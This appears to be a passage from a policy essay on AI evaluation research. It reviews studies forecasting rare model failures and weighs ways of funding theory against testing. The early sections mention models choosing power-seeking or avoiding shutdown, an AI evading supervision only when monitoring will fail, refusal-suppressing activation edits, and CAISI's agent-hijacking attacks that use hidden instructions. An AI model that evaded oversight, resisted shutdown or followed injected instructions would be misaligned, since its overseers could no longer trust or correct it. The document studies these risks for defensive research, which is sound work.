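To test the forecasts, the team had an AI model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to predict how Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both would respond to much larger sets. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the test queries instead of only the ten riskiest. The table shows the typical factor by which each forecast was too high or too low:

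| Forecast | Ten riskiest queries | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| **Highest failure probability of any query** | 47 | 235 |
| **Share of queries above a set failure probability** | 6 | 4,500 |
| **Chance of at least one failure overall** | 19 | 330 |

The method based on the riskiest queries is clearly better, but its typical error, a factor of 47, is still large. That error is also hard to reconcile with the team's report that 72% of forecasts of the highest failure probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must typically have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. Many of these errors are probably harmless, because they concern probabilities that are tiny either way. Forecasts improved with larger tests, and 86% were within a factor of ten when the team used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000. About a third of all the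 method's forecasts were too low, compared with 72% of those from the bell curve.

The team also used multiple-choice questions to test whether instructions would make Claude choose actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* reports that its forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. Those averages include cases where the test had already revealed the problem. Developers most need a forecast when no instruction in the test has made the model more likely than not to choose the bad action. In those cases, the errors were 14 and 18 points.

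Jones and colleagues forecast at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the test. They think reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because a billion queries is six orders of magnitude beyond a test of 1,000, and the ten riskiest queries in that test cover only one. They also assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same source, so their forecasts don't cover attackers who adapt to the model's answers. The method would also miss Hilton's model, because if no test query mentions 2032, the riskiest test queries give no evidence of how the model behaves when one does.

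### Combining the two approaches

Jones and colleagues suggested that importance sampling could reduce the computation needed to measure failure probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), at New York University and Columbia, used it in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first showed that testing one answer per request misses many failures. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of 313 harmful requests succeeded. When the team sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% succeeded at least once.

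To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, the team altered a model's activations to make it less likely to refuse, then sampled answers from this unsafe version. The more the alteration had raised a harmful answer's probability, the less weight they gave it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, for example, they could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, whereas ordinary sampling with 500 answers would usually find no failures.

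Rewording a request sometimes changed its failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording is of little use for predicting another's. Angell and colleagues therefore used extreme value theory, as Jones and colleagues had, to predict the risk from requests they had not tested. Their method requires access to a model's internals, which most outside testers don't have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which cites their work, deals with models whose internals testers can't access.

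Anthropic's approach is closer to practical use than ARC's, since the company ran it on models it was selling, although neither the paper nor the company's summary reports a release decision that relied on it. Being closer to use does not make it preferable in general, because the two groups wanted different assurances. Anthropic forecasts failures that become likely when people ask often enough. ARC wants to find failures that may depend on a condition no tester has thought of, and a better fit to the riskiest test queries would not help find them.

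AISI is offering to fund work on the harder problem through its Alignment Project, which gives grants to outside researchers without requiring them to test any particular model. In *Probabilistic Methods*, one of the project's lists of research problems, AISI asks for new ways to estimate low probabilities. Its reason is close to ARC's: an AI system trying to escape supervision might misbehave only in the rare cases where supervision will fail, and a benchmark with a small sample would miss those cases. In the list, AISI recommends Wu and Hilton's paper and an earlier study of computer vision, but does not mention Jones and colleagues.

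This is separately funded theory, even though a testing institute runs the programme. The choice of problem makes sense because a company that serves billions of queries has its own reasons to pay for forecasts like Anthropic's, but less reason to pay for a method that may not work on trained networks for years.

AISI suggests two ways to start. The first is to find better methods for Wu and Hilton's benchmarks. Progress would be easy to measure, but only on models with up to four layers. The second is to find out whether a model contains enough information for someone to construct the situations in which it would behave maliciously. This question is much closer to what AISI needs to know about the models it tests, but there is no agreed measure of success.

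## What studies of grants, papers and patents show

Studies of thousands of grants or millions of papers show that research with a practical use often does well as science too, and that basic research leads to patents about as often as applied research does. These studies are harder to slant than a choice of individual examples, such as Pasteur for use-inspired research or Bohr for pure research, because they also include projects that led nowhere. But they provide little evidence about what a funder would gain by changing the terms of its grants, and none of them is about measurement.

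### ARPA-E's papers and patents

The US Department of Energy funds basic research through its Office of Science and applied research through other offices, such as the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE). ARPA-E, which applies the ARPA model to energy, funds both. Comparing it with the other offices is therefore a rough test of whether funding both together means doing worse at one of them.

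In the working paper *Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy*, Goldstein and Narayanamurti (2017) checked which of nearly 4,000 awards had led to a paper, a patent or both. The department made the awards between 2010 and 2015, mostly to businesses and universities. The odds of producing both were at least five times as high for ARPA-E's awards as for similar awards from the rest of the department. In the abstract of the journal version, Goldstein and Narayanamurti (2018) wrote only that ARPA-E's awards were "significantly more likely" to produce both.

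*Fact of the Week* (2018), from the Washington think tank ITIF, reported the result as "five times more likely", but the result was five times the odds. If 10% of ARPA-E's awards produced both a paper and a patent, their odds would be 1 to 9. A fifth of those odds is 1 to 45, or a chance of about 2%, so ARPA-E's awards would be between four and five times as likely to produce both. The slip matters little here because few awards produced both. If half of ARPA-E's awards had produced both, five times the odds would have meant only three times the chance.

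Goldstein had already compared the offices for the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017):

| | ARPA-E | Office of Science | EERE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Awards with at least one paper** | 44% | 27% | 18% |
| **Awards with at least one patent** | 13% | 2% | 5% |
| **Money awarded per patent** | $8.2 million | $18.1 million | $28.4 million |

ARPA-E's awards were larger than the Office of Science's and ran slightly longer. After Goldstein adjusted for these differences, awards from the two agencies produced papers at the same rate, and other scientists cited those papers equally often. ARPA-E's awards still produced more patents.

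ARPA-E's researchers had a use in view and published as much as those funded by the Office of Science, which supports Stokes's argument. The patent comparison with the Office of Science is weaker evidence, since an office that funds basic science will naturally produce few patents. EERE is a fairer comparison, and the odds of getting at least one patent were three times higher at ARPA-E than at EERE.

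The counts were also taken early, since a patent took four years on average and most ARPA-E projects had started more recently than that. By March 2026, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU, 2026), ARPA-E had spent $4.21 billion and its projects had produced 1,240 patents and more than 8,800 papers. That is about $3.4 million per patent, less than half the earlier figure, probably in part because older projects had had time to produce patents. The association, which was making the case for ARPA-E, gave no matching totals for the other offices, so the new figure can't show whether ARPA-E kept its lead.

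### The start-ups that ARPA-E turned down

According to the National Academies, ARPA-E's programme directors choose projects largely at their own discretion and do not have to follow reviewers' scores. If the directors are good at picking teams that would have patented anyway, ARPA-E will look productive even if its money and management change nothing.

Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) tried to separate these explanations in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*. They compared 25 start-ups that won ARPA-E awards in 2010 with other young clean-energy companies, including some that ARPA-E had rejected but publicly "encouraged". The encouraged companies had come close to winning, so they should resemble the winners more than a random company would.

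The winners and the rejected companies were still not very similar. Before 2010, 56% of the winners had filed a patent, compared with 38% of the rejected companies, and 56% had raised venture capital, compared with 18%. The team therefore adjusted for earlier patents and venture capital, as well as each company's age and line of business. After the adjustment, the winners filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies between 2011 and 2014 (range 1.5 to 3.2 times). The rejected companies filed no more of these than clean-energy start-ups in general, so the winners' lead was not simply due to inventive companies applying to ARPA-E.

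Goldstein and colleagues admit that the programme directors may have seen promise that the data don't record. The directors may also have encouraged companies to file patents, which ARPA-E celebrates as results. Norm Augustine, who chaired the committee whose report urged the agency's creation, distrusts patent counts. In *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* (Physics Today, 2020), he said that in some places people get four or five patents where one would do, to look better to a funder or a boss. Such padding probably doesn't fully explain the winners' lead, which remained when the team gave more weight to patents that later patents cited.

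The winners did better than the rejected companies but had no clear commercial advantage over other clean-energy start-ups. They were no more likely to survive, find a buyer or go public, and they raised no more venture capital. With only 25 winners, however, the study could have missed a large effect. The range for venture capital was 0.7 to 5.1 times what similar companies raised.

David Danielson, ARPA-E's first programme director, told Physics Today that he had found $230 million of venture capital that the study missed. ARPA-E also complained that the study ignored companies that grew out of its university projects, such as the battery maker QuantumScape. Goldstein replied that she had included only companies that existed at the time of the award, to compare like with like. That is the right choice for a comparison, but it leaves out university spin-offs, one of the main ways research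 money produces companies.

Even if ARPA-E caused all of the extra patents, the data can't show which parts of its support were responsible. Companies receive money, expert managers and help with commercialisation together, all under the threat of cancellation. A funder of evaluation research that wanted the expert managers without the threat couldn't tell from these data whether that would work.

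### Papers that patents cite

A second group of studies starts from publications instead of grants. Inventors have to list the earlier work that bears on their invention, and the list sometimes includes scientific papers. *The Dual Frontier* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2017) used these lists to connect nearly 5 million American patents with 32 million papers. A paper that a patent cites is one step away from the patent, the papers cited by that paper are two steps away, and so on.

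Of the papers with at least one citation, 80% led to a patent through some chain of this kind, and 61% of patents led back to a paper. *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (Madhusoodanan, 2017) reports that papers cited directly by a patent were four times as likely as others to be among the most cited in their field. Jones concluded that the work closest to application also has the most impact within science.

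Quality could explain this result just as well. Papers vary widely in quality, and nobody reads some of them, as Poege et al. (2019), in *Science quality and the value of inventions*, point out. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 papers are excellent. Patents cite 25% of the excellent papers and 3% of the others. Separately, 20% of the excellent papers and 1% of the others become scientific hits. Among papers of the same quality, those that patents cite are no more likely than the rest to become hits, yet the totals look like this:

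| | A patent cites the paper | No patent cites it |
|---|---|---|
| **Excellent papers** | 250 | 750 |
| **Other papers** | 270 | 8,730 |
| **Hits** | 53 | 237 |
| **Share that are hits** | 10% | 2.5% |

Papers cited by patents could be four times as likely to be hits even if usefulness contributed nothing to their success. Usefulness may contribute to the real figure, but a ratio of four alone doesn't show a funder that choosing useful problems makes science better.

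This evidence also fits Stokes's idea imperfectly, because he classified research by what the researcher was trying to do, whereas a patent shows what somebody else did with the result, on average about six years later. Universities and other non-profit institutions wrote nearly 80% of the papers that patents cited directly, while companies filed most of the patents. Jones and Ahmadpoor say this division of labour fits the linear model. Some of the cited researchers may have had as little interest in practical use as Bohr.

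Scharfmann, Marx and Fleming (2025), in *Pasteur's quadrant researchers bring novelty, impact to publishing, and patenting*, come closer to Stokes's idea by studying researchers. They report that researchers in Pasteur's quadrant bring novelty and impact to both publishing and patenting. Very able people may be good at both activities, and a rich laboratory can pay for both ambitious research and patent lawyers, so the finding need not mean that aiming for a practical use improves the science.

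One way to test the first explanation is to compare inventors with other successful scientists. *Not like the others* (2025) found that later patents cited biomedical companies' inventions more often when the inventor had recently published in a top general biomedical journal. These inventions were cited more often even than those of "star" scientists who had not. Ability alone therefore seems an incomplete explanation, unless a recent paper in a top journal is a better sign of ability than being a star.

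AI research shows a similar link between science and patents. Wang et al. (2025) studied more than 680,000 AI papers and found that patents were more likely to cite the disruptive ones. A paper is usually called disruptive if later authors cite it without citing the work it built on. The finding suggests that industry draws on more than minor improvements, but it doesn't show whether the disruptive papers began with a practical problem.

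### Basic grants and basic scientists

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest funder of life science. *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) traced patents back to 365,380 NIH grants, nearly all those made between 1980 and 2007. About 8% of the grants led directly to a patent, but 31% led to a paper that a private company's patent cited. Counting only the researchers' own patents would miss most of the grants' effect on patenting.

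Patents cited work from 35% of grants whose summaries mentioned a disease, compared with 30% of other grants. The grants that did not mention a disease took longer to lead to patents on approved drugs, but they eventually led to a similar number, and that number was levelling off more slowly.

Comparing the grants by who chose the problem is more useful to a funder, because funders can decide who chooses. NIH named the problem in its call for about a quarter of the grants, and researchers proposed their own problems for the rest. The two groups led to patents at similar rates, though the grants for NIH's named problems led to slightly more patents on approved drugs.

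Li and colleagues conclude that basic research was nearly as productive as applied research, with little sign that it was much more productive. But NIH is a health agency, and even its studies of yeast and worms have some connection to medicine, so much of what Li and colleagues call basic may be use-inspired in Stokes's terms. The result supports letting researchers inside a practical agency choose general problems, but it is weaker evidence about research with no use in view.

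In *Asymmetric Impact of Basic Scientists during Applied Shift*, Kaku, Bito and colleagues (2025) asked what basic scientists contribute to a team. They had GPT-4o rate 45,000 abstracts from 0 (basic) to 1 (applied), then trained a simpler model on those ratings to score 62 million papers. They averaged the scores of each scientist's first ten papers and labelled the fifth of scientists with the lowest averages "basic", regardless of their later work.

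The researchers compared papers that had a basic scientist among their authors with papers that had none, matching them on field, year, topic, team size, seniority, range of expertise and the authors' earlier citations. Papers with a basic scientist were 38% more likely to reach the top 1% for citations. Having an applied scientist made no substantial difference. If the usual chance is 1%, a 38% increase means about 14 such papers in every 1,000 instead of 10.

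In more applied research, the effect on reaching the top 1% was larger and the effect on average citations was smaller. Basic scientists therefore seem to help applied teams produce occasional big successes more than they improve the typical paper. In business, economics and the social sciences, the effect was negative.

The matching did not include the authors' university. This is a serious gap because Kaku and colleagues also report that basic scientists cluster at universities like Harvard, Stanford and Oxford. Papers from these universities may attract more citations for other reasons. Their score also puts all research on the single line from basic to applied that Stokes rejected.

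The two studies also disagree about medicine. Kaku and colleagues found that the more applied a medical paper was, the less often patents cited it, while Li and colleagues found a small difference in the opposite direction. One team used a language model's ratings of papers and the other used disease keywords in grant summaries, so the answer depends partly on how each team decided what counted as basic.

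If the effect of basic scientists is real, it supports putting people with theoretical training on testing teams. It is weaker evidence on whether theory should have a separate budget. But someone had to fund the first ten papers those people wrote. Kaku and colleagues found that new researchers now start out more applied than earlier ones did, and a testing institute can't correct that just by hiring.

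### Why patents and citations miss measurement science

All these studies use patents or citations to assess research, and both are poor signs of progress in measurement. A company can sell a better battery and stop rivals from copying it. It has much less to gain from owning a unit like the ohm or a formula for comparing exam candidates, because these become more valuable as more people use them. A grant for measurement research could therefore fully succeed without producing a patent.

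Patents are an imperfect record even of inventive work. Chang, Chen and Huang (2021), in *Do extraordinary science and technology scientists balance their publishing and patenting activities?*, studied 12 people who had won the main American national medals for both science and technology. One had never received a patent.

Counting the papers that patents cite helps somewhat, because it credits research that someone else turned into a product. But the citations are unreliable. *In-Text Patent Citations* (Bryan, Ozcan and Sampat, 2019) compared the papers listed on a patent's front page, which most studies count, with those mentioned in its text, where inventors describe what they did. Only 24% of the front-page papers also appeared in the text, and only 31% of the papers in the text appeared on the front page. A study that switched lists would therefore credit mostly different papers.

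Theory does especially badly when studies count only direct patent citations. Jones and Ahmadpoor found that mathematics was among the fields that patents were least likely to cite directly, although it had substantial indirect links. Much measurement work, including NIST's, appears in technical reports and standards, and the National Academies note that patents cite non-peer-reviewed literature nearly as often as formal publications. A study that follows only journal papers will therefore miss part of this work. The National Academies also put the typical delay between a paper and its citation in a patent at nearly ten years, so AISI's 2026 study of token limits might not appear in patent data until the mid-2030s.

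Scientific citations arrive sooner, but they partly reflect convenience. The BLEU score for translation stayed popular despite its known flaws, and reporting a BLEU score in a new paper was a reason to cite it. An axiom that exposes a mistaken assumption might be much better measurement science but get far fewer citations. Arati Prabhakar, then director of DARPA, told the National Academies' committee that there were "no viable metrics for judging success" for an agency that seeks transformational innovations. Her claim is close to true for measurement research, although she had a budget to defend.

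### A better test

To measure what a grant achieves, a researcher needs to know what the same people would have done without it. Nobody can observe that directly, so the best available comparison is often with applicants who narrowly missed funding. If reviewers score proposals out of 100 and fund those that score at least 80, proposals that scored 81 and 79 are probably about equally good. A large difference between applicants just above and just below the cutoff several years later would therefore be good evidence that the funding mattered.

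Goldstein and colleagues chose ARPA-E's encouraged applicants with this design in mind, but the agency gave them no scores showing who had come closest. NIH does keep scores, and *Public R&D Investments and Private Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff-Zivin and colleagues, 2013, early draft) uses features of its peer review to address the same selection problem when estimating how many private patents NIH grants lead to. Neither study covers evaluation research.

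A near-miss study of evaluation grants would need a better outcome measure than patents. It could measure whether the method still works on models released after the grant ended, and whether any testing organisation other than the authors' own has adopted it. Both outcomes would show whether a result holds beyond the test that prompted it, and an independent panel could assess them without knowing which applicants had won grants.

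The small number of applicants near the funding line would be a problem. Suppose that 12 of 40 narrow winners produce a method that others adopt, compared with 6 of 40 narrow losers. The grants would appear to have doubled the success rate from 15% to 30%, but the difference is only about 1.6 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. The study would need about 120 applicants on each side of the line to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. A funder would probably have to combine several rounds of grants or join with other funders that kept the same records.

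Comparing grant winners with rejected applicants could also make good grants look useless. If a winner publishes a better way to calculate error margins, the rejected applicants can use it immediately. Their work improves too, so the grant's success shrinks the gap between the groups. This matters less for batteries, where a patent stops rivals from using an invention for years.

Even a perfect near-miss study would show only whether a grant was better than no grant, not whether separately funded theory is better than research inside a testing organisation. To test that, a funder would have to find teams willing to work either way and randomly assign some to a theory grant with no testing duties and others to a post among testers. Few theorists would agree to have their workplace for five years chosen at random. A more practical version would keep everyone in place and randomise their terms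 of work. For example, a testing institute could give a randomly chosen half of its measurement researchers two years in which nobody may ask them to help with a release.

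## Ways of funding AI evaluation research

Funders of AI evaluation research can pay for research inside a testing body, give separate grants for theory, or run a mission programme that pays theorists and testers together. They have to choose without experimental evidence comparing these options. Congress has mostly chosen the first for US government work on AI measurement. Its budget documents don't divide the money between research and testing, so managers have to decide how much research to keep in a busy year.

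### Three designs

| | Research inside a testing body | Separate grants for theory | Mission programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Example** | AISI's Science of Evaluation team | AISI's Alignment Project | DARPA's AIQ |
| **Who chooses the problems** | Managers, according to what the tests need | Researchers, sometimes from a funder's list | The programme manager |
| **What counts as success** | More reliable tests and better decisions | Results that other researchers value | A numerical target that a separate team checks |
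| **How long the money lasts** | As long as the body keeps its budget | The term of the grant | Two 18-month phases, unless the manager stops a team sooner |
| **What researchers can publish** | Methods, and whatever results the companies' terms allow | Nearly everything | Nearly everything, since the work is unclassified |

The designs can coexist, as the first two do at AISI. Each has a typical failure. A testing body may accept a patch that works for only one benchmark. Reviewers of theory grants may reward elegant work that no tester will use. A team in a mission programme can hit the target without understanding why its method works.

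The limits on publication come from the testers' need for access to companies' models. Under agreements with leading AI companies, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can examine models before and after release and try to break their safeguards without violating the terms of service (NIST, 2026). It shares results confidentially to improve the safeguards and develop testing methods. Outside theorists usually lack this access, but they have no results to keep secret.

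### What Congress gave NIST for 2026

Congress directed "no less than $55,000,000" to NIST's AI research and measurement science for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Congress allowed "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI, with no minimum. The wording suggests that the $10 million is part of the $55 million, which would leave at least $45 million for NIST's other AI work.

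The figures come from an explanatory statement that accompanied the spending act. A section of the act, reproduced in the National Academies' *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), gives that statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as a conference committee's statement.

Neither sum can be split between testing and theory, so it would be wrong to call the $10 million a testing budget and the $45 million a theory budget. Congress gave CAISI its share for research, standards and testing together. CAISI tests models for dangerous abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, and also publishes general guidance on evaluation. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which has its own AI programme, aims to change how people measure whether AI is trustworthy, and also runs evaluations of AI-generated text, images,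 video and code.

Earlier requests had the same ambiguity. For fiscal 2025, NIST (2024) asked for a single increase of $47.7 million for AI "Research, Testing, and Standards". Congress kept NIST's overall research budget at the 2024 level of $857.2 million.

CAISI's spending limit has also stayed the same while models have improved. Public Knowledge (2025) noted that NIST could already spend up to $10 million a year on the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. Tests of AI agents have since become longer and more expensive.

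NIST's own research budget fell by $13.25 million in 2026, to $843.9 million, of which the AI minimum is about 6.5%. The account that pays for research rose by $392 million, according to Federal Budget IQ, but *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that $405.3 million of that account was for outside projects chosen by Congress. NIST planned to protect its work on critical and emerging technologies, which probably includes AI, and to spread the cut over other areas.

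Congress also passed the budget late. The fiscal year began in October 2025, but the act became law in January 2026, and the executive branch still had to review NIST's spending plan. A five-year research project at NIST depends on five annual budgets.

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged House appropriators to fully fund NIST's AI work for the following year. A larger budget would help, but if it were again undivided, managers could spend the whole increase on tests.

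Private donors sometimes combine the two as well, as the Audacious Project did in its grant to METR. The Alignment Project's grants are easier to classify as theory.

### The case for funding theory separately

In 1959 the economist Richard Nelson argued that companies spend too little on basic research because they can't capture most of its benefits. Suppose a better way to detect leaked test questions would cost $5 million to develop and save each of 20 AI companies $1 million. The total saving would be four times the cost, but no company would spend $5 million to save itself $1 million.

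Kenneth Arrow, another economist, explained in 1962 why the inventor of such a method could not simply sell it. A buyer can't judge what an idea is worth until she has seen it, and by then she no longer needs to pay. Even if a patent solved that problem, charging for the idea would be wasteful, because letting one more person use it costs almost nothing, and any price that rewards the inventor turns away some people who would have benefited.

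This argument strongly supports using public or charitable money, but it is a weak reason to keep theorists away from testers. AISI and NIST already spend public money and publish many of their methods for free. But a similar problem can arise inside a testing institute. If a manager is judged on this year's tests and lends two people to a general project, she loses all the work they would have done on those tests, while most of the benefit goes to other institutes and later years.

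The second argument for separation is that nobody can schedule a discovery. Lorsch, Tabak and Bertagnolli, three senior officials at the US National Institutes of Health, make this case for biomedicine in *Applied research won't flourish without basic science*. One of their examples is the cancer drug cisplatin, which Barnett Rosenberg discovered while studying how electric fields affect dividing bacteria. A cancer programme with milestones would have had little reason to fund him. The officials say their agency spends about 51% of its budget on basic research, partly through awards that let scientists change direction.

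Their examples are all successes, and they were defending their own agency's policy. Still, Luce and Tukey's theory is a comparable case in measurement, because a grant that set a target for more accurate exam scores would not have led to it.

The third argument is independence. A tester who relies on a company for early access has a reason to avoid offending it, even if nobody makes a threat. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. A mathematician who studies published results needs no such approval, but her independence still depends on who pays her, and AI companies also fund academic research on evaluation. Microsoft, for example, helped pay for Zhou and colleagues' ability scales.

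An amendment drafted for the House Science Committee (2026) in June would let NIST give awards to universities and non-profit organisations for independent work on measuring AI risks. The awards could pay for "research or testing", including trials with real users, so the amendment would not guarantee any money for theory.

### The case for keeping theorists with testers

Testers see problems that outsiders don't know exist. CAISI, for example, studies agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in a file or message take control of an AI agent. Its staff built a replica of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They also built a system that repeatedly modifies attacks and keeps the ones that work best, to measure how much effort it takes to break each model.

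According to NIST, security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt. A fixed set of attacks tests only how a model handles those attacks, and a real attacker changes the attack when it fails. Someone working only from published benchmark scores could suspect the overestimate but would struggle to show how large it is.

Testers can also refute a theory quickly. Suppose a theorist predicts that a new model will pass 70% of a large pool of tasks. If the theory is right and testers draw 100 tasks at random, the model should pass about 61 to 79 of them in 95% of such tests. A result of 45 would be strong evidence against the theory, and the theorist could have it within days of the model's arrival. If she had to wait for public results, she might spend another year extending a wrong theory.

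These advantages depend on access to data. A funder can provide that access, as DARPA does in AIQ, without employing the theorists in a testing institute. BRIDGE relied on METR's published results, but public data arrive late, leave out unreleased models, and may omit the full records that show whether a model cheated.

Neither side's argument applies to every problem. Researchers don't need access to unreleased models to prove results about what test scores can show, but they do need it to study how those models cheat. The findings of such a study could be out of date by the time an outside grant began.

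### Narayanamurti's dividing line

Venkatesh Narayanamurti, who co-wrote the study of ARPA-E's papers and patents, thinks funders often separate science from technology. He and a colleague at Sandia National Laboratories argue that funders should insulate research from development instead.

They use "research" for work whose results nobody can schedule, and "development" for carrying out a plan whose steps are mostly known. Both occur in science and in technology. Inventing the blue LED was technological research, while calculating the properties of another semiconductor by a known method is scientific development. They blame Vannevar Bush for the habit of equating research with science and development with technology. Funders who wanted to protect research then separated scientists from engineers, although scientists and engineers often help each other. At Bell Labs, for example, researchers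 discovered the transistor effect and invented the transistor at almost the same time.

Applied to AI evaluation, the distinction would look like this:

| | Research | Development |
|---|---|---|
| **Theory** | Finding out what a score means when a model can cheat | Calculating error margins for another benchmark by a known formula |
| **Testing tools** | Inventing a way to detect cheating on long tasks | Running a new model through an existing set of tests |

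On this view, a funder should put the two kinds of research in one team, with access to the latest models, and have other people run the scheduled tests. This is better than simply separating theory from testing, because the inventor of a new test would work with the mathematician who can explain its results. AISI's study of token limits was research in this sense, although it contained no new theorem.

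Narayanamurti's other principle is to fund people instead of projects. He argues that if someone can list a project's milestones in advance, it is development rather than research. This would count against AIQ, which has targets and 18-month phases. But ARPA-E also sets milestones and cancels projects, and its awards did well on both papers and patents in his study. Milestones may do less harm than he fears if a manager can change them during the project.

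He also admits that judging people is hard. Managers may set easy goals so that weak researchers appear to succeed, or rate everyone excellent. His examples of institutions that judged researchers well include Bell Labs, a famous success, so his evidence has the same weakness as Stokes's.

### Douglas's six sets of rules

In Issues in Science and Technology's *A Science Funding System Beyond the Linear Model*, the philosopher Heather Douglas proposed in 2026 that governments drop the distinction between basic and applied research. She would divide research into six kinds, each with its own rules for funding and for judging success. She doesn't discuss AI evaluation, but most of her kinds have a plausible counterpart there:

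| Kind of research | Douglas's rule | Possible counterpart in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| **Mission-directed** | An agency sets a practical goal and judges the work by it | AIQ |
| **Engaged public** | A public group helps frame the problem and judges the result | Tests of a medical chatbot designed with patients |
| **Private-interest** | Companies pay for most of it | A developer's tests of its own products |
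| **Regulatory** | Companies pay fees to an independent institute, which chooses the researchers | Tests that a law requires before release |
| **Big Science infrastructure** | Experts argue for and against the project before a jury | A shared store of test results, though at far lower cost |
| **Curiosity-based** | A lottery among competent proposals | Work on the axioms of measurement |

Her rule for regulatory research addresses the independence problem. She cites more than 20 years of studies showing that when companies pay for trials of their own drugs and pesticides, the results tend to favour them. Under her rule, an AI company would still pay for the tests but could not choose the testers or control their methods. The rule would work only if the law excluded all other evidence.

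The lottery would make it easier to tell whether theory grants work. Reviewers would remove incompetent proposals, and chance would decide among the rest. Winners and losers would differ only by luck, so comparing them would be cleaner than a near-miss study. If 40 proposals pass the screen each year and the money covers ten, each has a 25% chance of winning that year, and one that stays in the pool for three years has a 58% chance of winning at some point. The drawback is that a lottery ignores whatever reviewers know about which of the 40 are best.

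Use-inspired basic research fits this scheme poorly. Under Douglas's rule for missions, the agency should stop paying for a line of research when it no longer serves the goal, however interesting it has become. She approves of the US Defense Department's decision to stop funding ecological research that no longer helped it manage its land. Georg Rasch began with a ministry's question about remedial reading. Under a strict mission rule, his funding would have ended once the ministry had its answer, and he would have had to enter the lottery to develop the general theory. A funder could reduce this problem by reserving some lottery places for testers who have found a puzzle their employer has no reason to solve.

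### How tests use up research time

An invented example shows how testing can crowd out research. A testing institute has ten researchers who each work 46 weeks a year, for a total of 460 person-weeks. Each test of a new model takes five people six weeks, or 30 person-weeks. Six tests a year use 180 person-weeks and leave 280 for research. Twelve tests use 360 and leave 100, so doubling the number of tests cuts research time by nearly two-thirds.

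The interruptions make this worse. Suppose that the ten researchers form two teams, which share the tests equally and space them evenly through the year:

| Tests a year | Research time left | Research weeks per person | Time between a team's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **6** | 280 person-weeks | 28 | About 9 weeks |
| **12** | 100 person-weeks | 10 | Less than 2 weeks |

With six tests, a researcher can spend two uninterrupted months on a problem three times a year, but with twelve she never gets even two weeks. She can still tidy up software or correct a formula, but she can't do work that needs two months of concentration. An institute in this position might truthfully report that more than a fifth of its staff time goes to research, yet produce no general results.

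Hiring more people would help, but good candidates are scarce. In March 2026 NIST asked its outside advisers how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster.

### Protecting research time

Bowman's committee thought deliberate policies could prevent crowding out. The cost of some of these policies to the invented institute can be calculated.

The simplest option is protected time. If every researcher keeps 40% of the year for research, the institute has 184 person-weeks for research and 276 for tests, which is enough for nine tests. If a minister or a company wants twelve, the institute can protect the research time only if it refuses three, delays them, or hires two more full-time testers.

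How the research time is scheduled also matters. Forty per cent of a year could mean two days a week or a single block of about 18 weeks. Two days a week are easy to give up when a test is late, and the next test will probably be late too. A block is harder to take back, especially if the researcher spends it at a university. The institute could also require someone outside the testing team to approve each interruption, and publish the number of weeks lost. A funder could then check whether the research time was protected, which nobody can do from a budget line that combines research and testing.

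Research time would be easier to protect if four of the ten staff did only research. The institute would have the same 184 person-weeks and would not need to defend them week by week. But the four might lose touch with the tests and start solving problems that don't matter in practice. They could also be the first to lose their jobs in a bad budget year, because no company or minister is waiting for their results. The Berlin institute made major discoveries under both arrangements, so it is weak evidence for either. Rotation is a reasonable compromise. A tester who has just spent a year on failed tests could replace one of the four and bring the latest puzzles with her.

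A third remedy is to require the institute to publish its methods after each test. This would help outsiders but take more staff time. If each report took ten person-weeks, twelve reports would take 120, and the busy institute has only 100 left, so a funder that imposes this rule should pay for the writing. Reports that only described the procedure would also do little for theory, because theorists need the results as well.

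If the institute publishes everything, developers can train models on the questions. For some purposes, it could release results without the questions. A table showing which models passed which numbered tasks is enough to fit an item response model and doesn't reveal the answers. Studying why models fail requires more detail, so the institute could let a few outside researchers read full records under a confidentiality agreement. The agreement should protect the questions and any dangerous details but leave the researchers free to publish their methods and conclusions, even if these embarrass the company or the institute.
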